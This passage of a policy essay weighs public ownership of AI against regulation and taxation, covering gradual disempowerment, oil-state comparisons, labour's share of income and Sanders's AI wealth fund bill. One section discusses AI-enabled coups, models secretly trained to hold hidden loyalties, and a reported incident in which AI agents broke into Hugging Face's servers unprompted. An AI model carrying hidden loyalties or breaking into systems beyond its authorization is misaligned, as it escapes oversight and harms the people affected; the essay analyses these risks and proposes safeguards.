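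The threat to withhold investment is harder to measure, because a company rarely has to state it. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right. Heise's *High energy costs and regulations* adds that OpenAI also mentioned predictable rules on copyright. This looks like structural power, but OpenAI was cutting its spending before a stock-market listing and might have paused anyway. The project was also small. OpenAI had planned to rent up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, which would have added less than 1.5 percent to the computing capacity it was already using, even if each chip had the capacity of three H100s.

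Some American governments have been willing to lose investment. In July 2026 New York's governor paused new AI data centres for up to a year, despite warnings about jobs (Chu, 2026, *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*). *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Arizona's legislators moved to suspend a tax exemption for data centres, and that 71 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed having one built in their area. President Trump, who wants more data centres, has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build them abroad. Such a tax would weaken the companies' threat to leave, but Trump gave no details and had not yet told his own officials about it (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

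Most of these measures concern electricity, water and land. A state that turns away a data centre changes where a developer trains its model, but has little effect on what the model can do or who may use it. The backlash is therefore good evidence that voters can beat AI companies on issues they notice, but weaker evidence that they can do so on technical rules that few people follow. A better test may come in the six states where Democrats won full control in November. *AI's blue state reckoning is growing* (Hem, 2026) reports that legislators in those states plan tougher laws on both data centres and AI.

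Companies that can defeat regulation could use the same power against nationalisation. A defender of Furendal's argument can reply that a transfer of ownership has to succeed only once, while supporters of regulation have to win again whenever a law comes up for revision. But governments can sell what they own. Britain began selling its telephone company in 1984 and privatised its railways in the 1990s. The companies' structural power is perhaps a better reason to act early, by whatever means, than to prefer public ownership to regulation.

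### Whether governments would still need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that elections are only part of what makes governments serve people. Governments have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, it argues that this need pushed states to extend political rights and pay for schools, because the economy required educated workers and the army required motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

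AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education. If machines did the policing and fighting, there would be no officers to refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they began. Laws could become too complicated for people to use if AI systems drafted and interpreted them. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would adopt AI to save money and keep up with rival states, and companies would use their growing wealth to press for more automation.

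In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off and still vote, but the politicians they elect depend on AI systems whose advice hardly anyone can assess. In the harsher version, people lose even basic freedoms.

Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Silicon Valley companies, for example, give programmers high salaries and free meals because programmers are valuable and could go to a competitor. If AI could do everyone's job more cheaply, companies would lose that reason to pay people well, and governments would have less reason to pay for schools.

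The argument holds only if AI replaces most human work, including that of soldiers and officials, and political rights erode once that work loses its value. Neither is certain. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which jobs AI will threaten. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and says AI may instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

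Retired people are a counterexample to any simple link between work and political rights. They do little paid work and no army would call them up, yet governments in rich democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote within institutions that still depend on everyone else's work. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy when hardly anyone's labour mattered.

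In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to organise and resist, and thinks the anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. After such conflict, present trends might reverse or branch in several directions. The American votes against data centres fit this description fairly well.

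Jedlička's objection weakens the forecast more than the mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but doubt it because companies would use their economic power to shape both policy and public opinion. Protest is also most effective while a government still needs the protesters' taxes and labour, so successful resistance in 2026 does not show that resistance would succeed twenty years later. Such resistance does make it more likely that people will use their leverage to build protections before they lose it.

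Some citizens could also lose leverage relative to others. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that "one person, one vote" assumes people bring roughly similar mental abilities to a collective decision. If those abilities come to depend on which model a person can run, access to frontier models will affect who can take part in politics effectively. This may be too pessimistic, because rich people have always been able to hire better lawyers and researchers, and a cheap model gives everyone else some of the same help.

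Citizens could lose leverage over their government under public ownership too. A government that owned every AI developer would receive the profits directly, and might need its citizens' taxes even less than one that had to tax private companies.

### What oil states suggest

Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* compare an AI-funded government to a rentier state, one that relies largely on income from a resource such as oil. A government that does not have to tax its people has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

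Drago and Laine compare the share of revenue that governments get from different sources. Oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes, through which governments might collect AI profits, provided 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022. If all other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would reach a share *s* of the total when they had grown to *x* times their 2022 level, where

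x = s/(1 − s) × 88.5/11.5.

That is 3.3 times for Norway's share and 23 times for Saudi Arabia's. If other revenue halved because people earned less, these multiples would also halve, to about 1.6 and 11.5. It would therefore not take an extraordinary boom for an OECD country to depend on AI as much as Norway depends on oil, but reaching Saudi Arabia's level would require a very different economy.

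When Norway struck oil in 1969, it had been a democracy since independence in 1905, apart from the German occupation, and it had a capable civil service with little corruption. Its voters could already remove a government that misused the oil money. The country remained a democracy and saved much of the money in a public fund. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979, well before the oil boom. His small entourage came to control the income, and most of the population stayed extremely poor. The oil in the ground belongs by law to the state in both countries, so public ownership cannot explain why they turned out so differently.

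Two cases are weak evidence, but Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

People whose work a ruler does not need may still have some leverage. Oman was an autocracy with about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Yet child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which can lead a ruler to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would last, because AI could help a ruler detect and suppress a revolt. Omanis also had no power to remove their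 sultan, even after they gained hospitals and schools.

Today's rich democracies have more in common with Norway in 1969 than with Equatorial Guinea, which is encouraging. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, including taxes on wages and spending. AI might also do the work of judges and police officers, which oil cannot. It would then change the institutions that protected Norway as well as the source of the government's money.

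### Seizing power with loyal AI systems

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, argued in 2025 that AI could remove this safeguard, because a few people who commanded AI systems able to do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers would need hardly anyone else.

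Concentrated control of AI could undermine democracy in several ways. A head of government might deploy military systems that obey the leader personally, even when this is illegal. Someone at an AI developer might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the armed forces might then install it. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies may develop abilities once reserved for states, such as cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, and use them internally without the democratic checks that apply to a government.

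A seizure of this kind could succeed only if the AI systems were capable enough, obeyed the plotters and faced no comparable opposing systems. The evidence that this could happen is indirect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, they demonstrated some of the necessary skill, but they were not carrying out anyone's plan. Plotters would have to trust systems that even their developers do not fully control. They would also have few people left to stop the AI if it turned against them, because it would have replaced their human helpers.

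A private company would start from a weak position if it tried to seize power. It has no army, it often rents its chips from someone else, and its rivals are usually only months behind. A president or prime minister already has soldiers, spies and legal authority. The people most likely to try may therefore be inside a government, and one example in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* is a government that combines AI with its security forces to repress citizens. Still, a company would not need its own army if the country's armed forces ran on its models, and a lead of a few months might be enough if it brought a large advantage in cyberattacks.

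Dividing control seems a more direct defence than changing the owner. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar suggested giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A president would then not have better AI than the courts and the legislature. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a set period, and that independent boards be able to revoke permission to use them. Outside auditors could also test models for hidden loyalties.

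None of these safeguards requires public ownership, and a single national developer might make it harder to divide control. Common Wealth, a British think tank that opposes Big Tech's control of AI, is cautious about state ownership in *Take Back the Future* (2024) because governments have used new technology to extend surveillance and strengthen the military-industrial complex. It calls for a variety of democratic owners instead.

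### Democracy inside companies

The political scientist Robert Dahl would have objected to the way AI companies make decisions even if they stayed out of politics. Furendal quotes Dahl's argument from 1985 that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it "must also be justified in governing economic enterprises". Managers, like governments, make decisions that other people have to obey, and Dahl thought those people were entitled to a vote in both cases.

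Dahl was concerned mainly with employees, who he thought should govern their own firms. Furendal starts from the broader idea that people should have a say in decisions that apply to them. On this view, it is not enough for a company's interests to match the public's, because the public never authorised the company's managers to decide. The most radical conclusion is that the public must own the company, since ownership confers control. A milder one is that civic organisations should have seats on its board.

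Critics of the comparison point out that an employee can resign and a customer can buy elsewhere, while few people can easily leave their country. This difference shrinks when a person's employer, bank and government all use the same model, because the person can't avoid it by cancelling a subscription. But being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to vote on it. A newspaper's choice of stories can affect a whole country, yet few supporters of democracy want the public to vote on which stories it runs.

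Liberals also worry about combining economic and political power. Furendal describes their ideal as a separation between the public and private spheres, which limits political power over what people do in the market. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that private economic strength can then check government, whereas a government that controls the economy can deprive its critics of money and work. A newspaper investigating a minister can currently choose among several private AI developers. If the government owned the only developer, the newspaper would have to rely on that minister's government for AI.

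That is a real protection, but it requires many independent owners and something to keep their money out of politics. AI companies also need permits, electricity and government contracts, which may make them reluctant to oppose a government. Friedman's argument is therefore a poor defence of leaving frontier AI to four or five companies. It better supports having more owners, although the cost of training frontier models limits how many there can be.

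## Whether the public must own AI to share its gains

Ownership brings income as well as control, and some people want the public to own AI mainly for the income. They usually argue that AI will replace human labour, so income will go to whoever owns the machines. Others argue that developers made their models out of writing, pictures and code that in some sense belong to everyone. But governments already redistribute income through taxes without owning the companies that earn it, so people who make either argument have to show what ownership would add.

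### Income when machines replace workers

Economists divide national income into labour's share, which is pay and benefits, and capital's share, which is profit, interest and rent. Capital means everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Whether capital's share rises as an economy accumulates more capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 2 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2.

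Suppose the elasticity is 2, and let *k* be capital per worker relative to today. Output per worker, also relative to today, is then

y = [(√k + 2)/3]².

If competition pays each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, capital's share of income is

√k/(√k + 2).

The 2 in this formula sets capital's share at one-third today, which is within its historical range. The last column of the table uses an elasticity of 0.5 instead.

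| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Capital's share | Capital's share at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 50% | 11% |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 3% |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 83% | 0.5% |

At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in capital raises capital's share from 33 to 83 percent. Wages quadruple, but output grows sixteenfold, and most of the increase goes to the owners of capital. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase almost wipes out capital's share, because extra machines add little without more people to run them. At an elasticity of 1, the share stays at a third.

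Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI will push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from below 1 to above it. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when wealthy people bought more machines, they lowered the return on machines and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect this correction to inequality to stop once robots can do everything people do, including building robots.

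A rising capital share makes incomes more unequal only if few people own capital. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so small investors cannot easily buy into them. Trammell and Patel conclude that without redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs.

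A public fund that held capital for everyone would give everyone part of the growing share of income that goes to capital. Trammell and Patel instead recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, worldwide if possible, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They accept that a state could own all the capital without central planning, since AI entrepreneurs could still compete. But they want many people to own capital because they think owning it brings power as well as income.

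### When labour would keep its share

Easy substitution can raise capital's share without bringing it close to 100 percent, as Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* People keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and rewards them for saving. In the model above, the return falls towards a third of today's level as capital accumulates. Suppose capital is now worth three years' output and so earns 11 percent a year before depreciation. If it depreciates by 5 percent a year and savers want another 3 percent, accumulation stops when the return reaches 8 percent. By then capital per worker has tripled, and capital's share is 46 percent.

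For a hundredfold increase, AI would also have to make capital much cheaper or more productive. Robots that build robots might do that. But Albrecht notes that rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete sooner, and a chip that loses 30 percent of its value each year has to earn far more than one that loses 5 percent.

People might also go on wanting things that only other people can provide, a possibility Trammell considers in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Someone with a warehouse full of cars and clothes might prefer a concert ticket to twice as much of everything else, in which case performers could end up with most of the income. Trammell doubts performers would earn that much, because natural beaches would stay scarce too, countries would keep trying to outspend each other on weapons, and better machine-made entertainment would compete for people's time.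 Arts, entertainment and recreation together account for only 1.1 percent of American GDP.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the scenario for a different reason. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine that AI takes over everything while property law stays the same. If he is right, owning shares might protect neither a public fund nor a billionaire.

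Other models are less reassuring. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital's share can approach 100 percent even when tasks are poor substitutes, because machines keep taking over more tasks. Wages also don't have to rise as they do in the table. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below about 3.

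### Labour's share so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in American business outside farming at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent over the year, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Using a broader measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 that workers received less than half of the country's income.

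Most of this fall came before modern AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labour's share at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. The economist Brent Neiman found similar declines in countries with strong unions and countries with weak ones. The declines were generally largest where computing and communications equipment prices had fallen fastest. He therefore blames technology more than market power, and considers AI one of the likeliest causes of the most recent drop.

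The economist Joel Prakken disputes the recent drop in labour's share of income. The official measure of output includes sales taxes and customs duties, which neither workers nor owners receive. American customs duties have surged, which lowers labour's measured share even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Prakken removes these taxes and finds no decline between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The correction seems sound, so the record low is weak evidence that AI has begun to shift income towards capital. But we can infer little about the future from his finding, because companies have only recently begun to use AI agents that could replace whole jobs.

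### Payment for humanity's shared work

The public might also have a claim on AI's income because of how developers made their models, whatever happens to jobs. Furendal starts with artists such as Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy paintings had an outsized influence on early image generators. A developer could pay such artists for a licence without changing who owns the company.

Most people's contributions are much harder to price. One person's posts and photographs make almost no difference to a model, and people who sell their personal data through specialised companies mostly earn between $5 and $15 a month. Consent is also a problem. Programmers began answering questions on the forum Stack Overflow in 2008, and many could not have known that the company would later sell their answers to AI developers.

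Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons that past and present generations built together. He draws on Thomas Paine, who argued in 1797 that the earth was originally everyone's common property and that people who took land into private ownership owed compensation to those who could no longer use it. Paine wanted each person to receive this compensation as a grant at age 21. Furendal applies the same reasoning to human culture, arguing that AI companies have enclosed a common inheritance for private gain and so owe everyone else a fair part of the value.

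One objection is that data are not used up. Unlike a farmer who fences a field, a company that copies a website doesn't stop others from using it. Developers also add a great deal of value by cleaning the data, designing the model and paying people to rate its answers. On a common reading of John Locke, people who mix their labour with a shared resource can make the result their own. Furendal compares the developer, on this view, to the owner of a hydroelectric plant, who sells electricity while the river flows on to the next plant.

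He replies that developers could enclose the commons cheaply only once. The first ones copied an internet full of free human writing. Later companies will pay more to use a poorer commons, because sites such as Stack Overflow now charge for access, AI-generated text is filling the web, and AI may ruin the newspapers that pay people to write well.

The reply holds up only in part. Furendal wrote in 2024, when researchers feared "model collapse", in which errors build up as developers train models on other models' output. Developers have since made large gains through reinforcement learning, which depends less on new human writing, so the old internet looks easier to replace than it did. But latecomers do have to pay for some of what the leaders took for free. The comparison with a river also fails when a model competes with its own sources, as when programmers ask a chatbot a question they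 would once have asked on Stack Overflow.

Even a successful reply would not establish how much the companies owe. Paine wanted landowners to pay for the land but keep the value of their improvements. By the same reasoning, AI companies would pay for the data but keep the value of their chips and research. That payment might be much less than the half of each company's stock that Sanders proposes to take. Furendal himself concludes that the data-commons argument supports fair compensation, which need not mean ownership. A capital grant or a basic income could provide that compensation while the companies stayed private.

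### Ownership compared with taxes and pledges

Ownership has to compete with several other ways of sharing AI's gains.

| Method | Revenue | Avoidance | Political durability | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public shares | Follows the companies' profits and value | Hard to escape, but growth may move to new companies | Dividends are easy to defend, but governments can sell shares | None, unless a fund pays foreigners or foreign funds buy shares |
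| Capital taxes | Potentially very large | High without international agreement | A new government can cut them | Other countries can tax AI sales at home |
| Land taxes | About 5 percent of income in the long run | Very low | Voters may see no link to AI | Every country can tax its own land |
| Basic income | None, since it spends revenue | Depends on the tax behind it | Many recipients would defend it | Usually residents only |
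| Data licensing | Small for most people | Developers can use other data | Rests on copyright and contracts | Creators anywhere could be eligible |
| Windfall clause | None below a very high profit | Companies can refuse to sign | Rests on a promise | Potentially worldwide |

None of these would raise much from AI developers today. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) mentions Amodei's suggestion of a 3 percent levy on revenue from AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in $105 billion a year in the summer of 2026, so the levy would have raised about $3 billion a year, or $9 for each American. A public stake in Anthropic would have gained value but probably wouldn't have paid dividends, because the company was losing money.

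In principle, shares and taxes can bring in the same amount. A government that owns a tenth of every company receives a tenth of all dividends, and so does one that taxes dividends at 10 percent. But most proposals for public ownership cover only AI developers, and the gains may end up elsewhere. Trammell and Patel note that railways made more money for the people who shipped goods on them than for their owners. In the competitive world of 2045 that Goldstein and Salib imagine, the public could own all four leading AI companies and receive only $400 billion in profit on $40 trillion of revenue. Taxes on all profits, or on consumption, would also reach the businesses and customers that benefited from cheap AI.

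Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour consumption taxes as a main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. They would tax AI systems directly only if autonomous systems produced most value and absorbed a growing share of resources themselves. Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. They still want to tax capital, because a flat consumption tax would leave ownership of capital concentrated.

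Land cannot move abroad or shrink in response to a tax, so a land tax is hard to avoid and does little economic harm. But a government cannot collect more than the land earns. Trammell and Patel put the income from all natural resources at roughly 5 percent of the world total. Taxing all of it would fund only about half of a basic income worth a tenth of national income. Including urban land would raise the limit for now, though they expect that advantage to fade if businesses can operate anywhere.

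With a threshold of one percent of world output, a company would owe nothing under the windfall clause until it made more than $1 trillion in profit a year, about ten times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. A company could also transform the economy without reaching the threshold. Each of Goldstein and Salib's four companies would make only $100 billion and owe nothing.

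The clearest advantage of public ownership over taxation is that it is harder to avoid. A multinational can record its profits in a low-tax country, but a shareholder owns part of the whole group, wherever it records them. Wealth taxes lose more to avoidance, though perhaps not disastrously. Under the assumptions Wossnig takes from studies of existing taxes, a 3 percent annual wealth tax would shrink the declared tax base by about 2 percent, and households would eventually move 6 percent of their shares offshore. A tax on tokens may be easier to avoid, because each developer decides how its software divides text into tokens. But a one-time transfer of shares to the public covers only companies that already exist, so a transfer before 2023 would have missed xAI.

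Investors can also escape a tax on capital by investing less. Albrecht assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at a fixed after-tax return. A 9 percent tax on capital income then raises the required pre-tax return by a tenth. In the earlier model, capital per worker would fall from 100 times today's level to 39 times, and wages would fall from 4 times today's level to 2.75 times. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, it would replace less than two-thirds of their loss. A rule that gave the public a free 9 percent stake in every new company would have the same effect, because private investors would keep only 91 percent of what their money earned.

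The tax would do less harm if savers accepted lower returns, and little harm if it fell on rents, meaning income beyond what it takes to get someone to supply an asset. Korinek and Lockwood recommend high taxes on rents from fixed assets, such as undeveloped land and unique datasets. Their principle gives the data-commons argument some economic support, but as a reason for a tax rather than for public ownership.

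Furendal's best argument for ownership is political. Many people see redistribution as taking what someone else has earned. If a citizens' fund owned part of the AI industry, people who had lost their jobs to automation could collect dividends as owners instead of asking taxpayers for help. Alaska's oil dividend has survived for decades, which suggests such payments can last. A windfall clause seems more fragile, and Furendal expects it to remain an empty promise, given how far companies such as OpenAI have retreated from their early ideals.

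Individuals could own the shares instead. Neiman proposes giving children publicly funded investment accounts at birth, with the deposits going to those in the neediest families. This would spread capital without making the state a large shareholder. But Trammell and Patel warn that in an automated economy, people who spent their capital would have no good way to earn it back. A fund that paid out only dividends would protect them and their children from that loss.

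But a fund alone would not make a basic income affordable. In Wossnig's simulation, a government that promises one without enough tax revenue falls into rapidly growing debt. Governments that tax adequately stay solvent and can buy shares with their surpluses. Solvency depends on how much the government taxes, whichever form of ownership the country chooses.

### Sharing gains with other countries

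Most countries have no frontier developer to tax or nationalise. Wossnig models a country such as Britain, which pays foreign companies for AI. In the model, these payments come to about an eighth of the country's output, and foreigners gradually acquire about 70 percent of its capital. Corporate taxes and taxes on robots or compute largely miss the payments, because the money leaves as a licence fee. The country can instead tax AI revenue earned within its borders, or withhold part of each fee before it goes abroad. The United States has threatened to retaliate against similar taxes on digital services, so a small country might struggle to keep such a tax.

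Poorer countries have more to lose. Trammell and Patel explain that these countries have been catching up by importing machines and pairing them with underused workers. They could not keep catching up this way if machines no longer needed workers. Natural resources would not make up for the loss, since they earn little of the world's income and foreign companies own many of them.

Developers trained their models on writing from all over the world, so by the data-commons argument, a fund that paid dividends only to Americans would leave most of the debt unpaid. The main attraction of a windfall clause is that it could send money anywhere, but it would pay out only if companies signed it and then made enormous profits. Other countries could also buy shares in AI companies on the open market, as Norway's oil fund does with foreign companies in general, but the countries that most need the income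 have the least money to invest.

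## Public shareholdings in AI companies

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would give a federal fund half the stock of AI companies, along with the attached votes. OpenAI and President Trump have also suggested public stakes, but they have talked mainly about sharing income, and OpenAI has reportedly proposed a stake of only 5%.

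### Which companies the bill covers

Sanders describes his targets as the largest AI companies, but the bill has a low threshold. It applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, about half a percent of OpenAI's revenue run rate in the summer of 2026. Four kinds of business count as AI:

- running AI data centres
- making chips and other computing equipment for AI
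- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, roughly a month's work for 10,000 H100 chips
- researching or making advanced robots

The bill's list covers Nvidia and the hyperscalers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It might also cover a manufacturer of self-driving tractors, because "advanced robotics" includes any machine that uses AI to do commercial work partly on its own. A start-up that crosses the threshold later would also owe the tax.

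A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Google, for example, would have to split its AI data centres, its TPU chips and DeepMind from search and advertising, and the two new companies could not share directors or run joint ventures. Because data centres and chips count as AI businesses, the public would own a half share in much of the country's compute as well as in the model developers.

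Ninety days is very little time for this. AT&T had about two years to prepare for its 1984 break-up. The separation rule also bars any entity with another line of business from "holding" an AI company, without defining the word. The rule would probably force Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI, and on a strict reading it might even exclude pension funds.

### How the government would get its half

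Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent instead of 50.

The government would receive half of every class of shares, including the special shares that give some founders extra votes. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would keep 30 percent, and the government would have 50 percent. Anthropic's trust chooses directors through a special class of stock, and the government would apparently receive half of that class too.

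Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also taxes later share issues, including shares that employees receive as pay. Suppose a company is worth $90 billion after the first transfer, and the government and private shareholders own $45 billion each. The company then sells new shares for $10 billion to build a data centre, which makes it worth $100 billion. It must also give the government the same number of new shares.

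| Owner | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Government | $45 billion | $50 billion |
| Earlier private shareholders | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion |
| Whole company | $90 billion | $100 billion |

The government gains $5 billion without contributing anything, and the earlier private shareholders lose $5 billion. They would break even only if the $10 billion data centre raised the company's value by $20 billion.

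This clause partly supports the warning in R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that the bill would deter innovation and hand China the lead in AI. A tax that fell only on existing shares would do less damage because past investments can't be undone, although investors might fear a second tax. A continuing tax on new shares directly discourages new investment. Companies could avoid it by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but Anthropic and OpenAI spend more than they earn, so they have no profits to reinvest, and heavy borrowing would make them more fragile. Sanders could fix much of this problem by dropping the clause, but the public's share would then shrink as companies grew.

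The bill also tries to stop companies from leaving. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US tax law would treat the combined company as American if the American company's former owners held more than half of it. The same would apply if managers ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt. These rules would cover a company that moved only its legal address, but they would do much less to stop researchers from resigning and founding their next company abroad.

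### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate its seven members, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists of candidates for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three. Some seats would be reserved for particular backgrounds, such as labour, privacy and national security. At most four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five years. They could not own stock in the companies, and they could not work for them for five years after leaving the commission. Politicians might still capture the commission, as they might any public owner.

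In his op-ed, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each company's board. The bill goes further by requiring the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders. It would also win most contested elections, since other shareholders rarely all vote, let alone vote the same way. It might therefore choose most of the directors.

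Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. These duties are stronger than the public benefit status that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that federal directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Sanders would accept part of that description, since he says in his office's statement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

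Another clause makes slowing down harder by forbidding the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. The clause protects customers from a government-run cartel. But Gan's race model suggests that the large safety gain comes when all the leading developers slow down together, and the timing of training runs and releases is central to how they compete. The commission could probably tell each company to test its models more carefully, but using its votes to impose the same pause on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would risk breaking the law that created the commission. Congress would still have to pass a separate law limiting how fast all developers can proceed, which it can do without owning any shares.

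### What each resident would receive

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and says a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 343 million residents. The $7 trillion estimate is less certain. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The table applies the same 5 percent payout to stakes of different sizes.

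| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies, on Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Half of the top seven companies, on the Washington Examiner's estimate | $2.5 trillion | $125 billion | $364 |
| 5 percent of the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic alone | $91 billion | $4.5 billion | $13 |

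The last row uses valuations from the summer of 2026, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Sanders's estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion, nearly eight times the combined value of those two. Most of the fund's value would have to come from chip and cloud companies, and its total value would depend on how much of each hyperscaler counted as an AI business.

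Finding the cash for payments would be harder. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to vote for the spending and could choose health care, education or housing over payments to individuals. The bill also bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends, and AI companies mostly pay little or nothing in dividends. Interviewed for *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute said he expects no normal dividends "for a very long time". If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value a year, close to the average for large American companies, each resident would get about $200.

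The commission could use its votes to demand larger dividends. But a company pays the same dividend on every share of a given class, so paying $350 billion to the fund would require paying another $350 billion to private shareholders. The total of $700 billion is not far below the $770 billion that Epoch AI expects the hyperscalers to spend on capital projects in 2026. If the commission instead sold 5 percent of its shares each year, the public's stake would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent within ten years, and its voting power would fall with it. As long as the companies pay small dividends, the public would have to choose between a large income and lasting control.

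### Who would bear the losses

Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lose value. Sanders told the Associated Press that even if the AI bubble bursts, "We're not going to lose any money" (Newsday, 2026).

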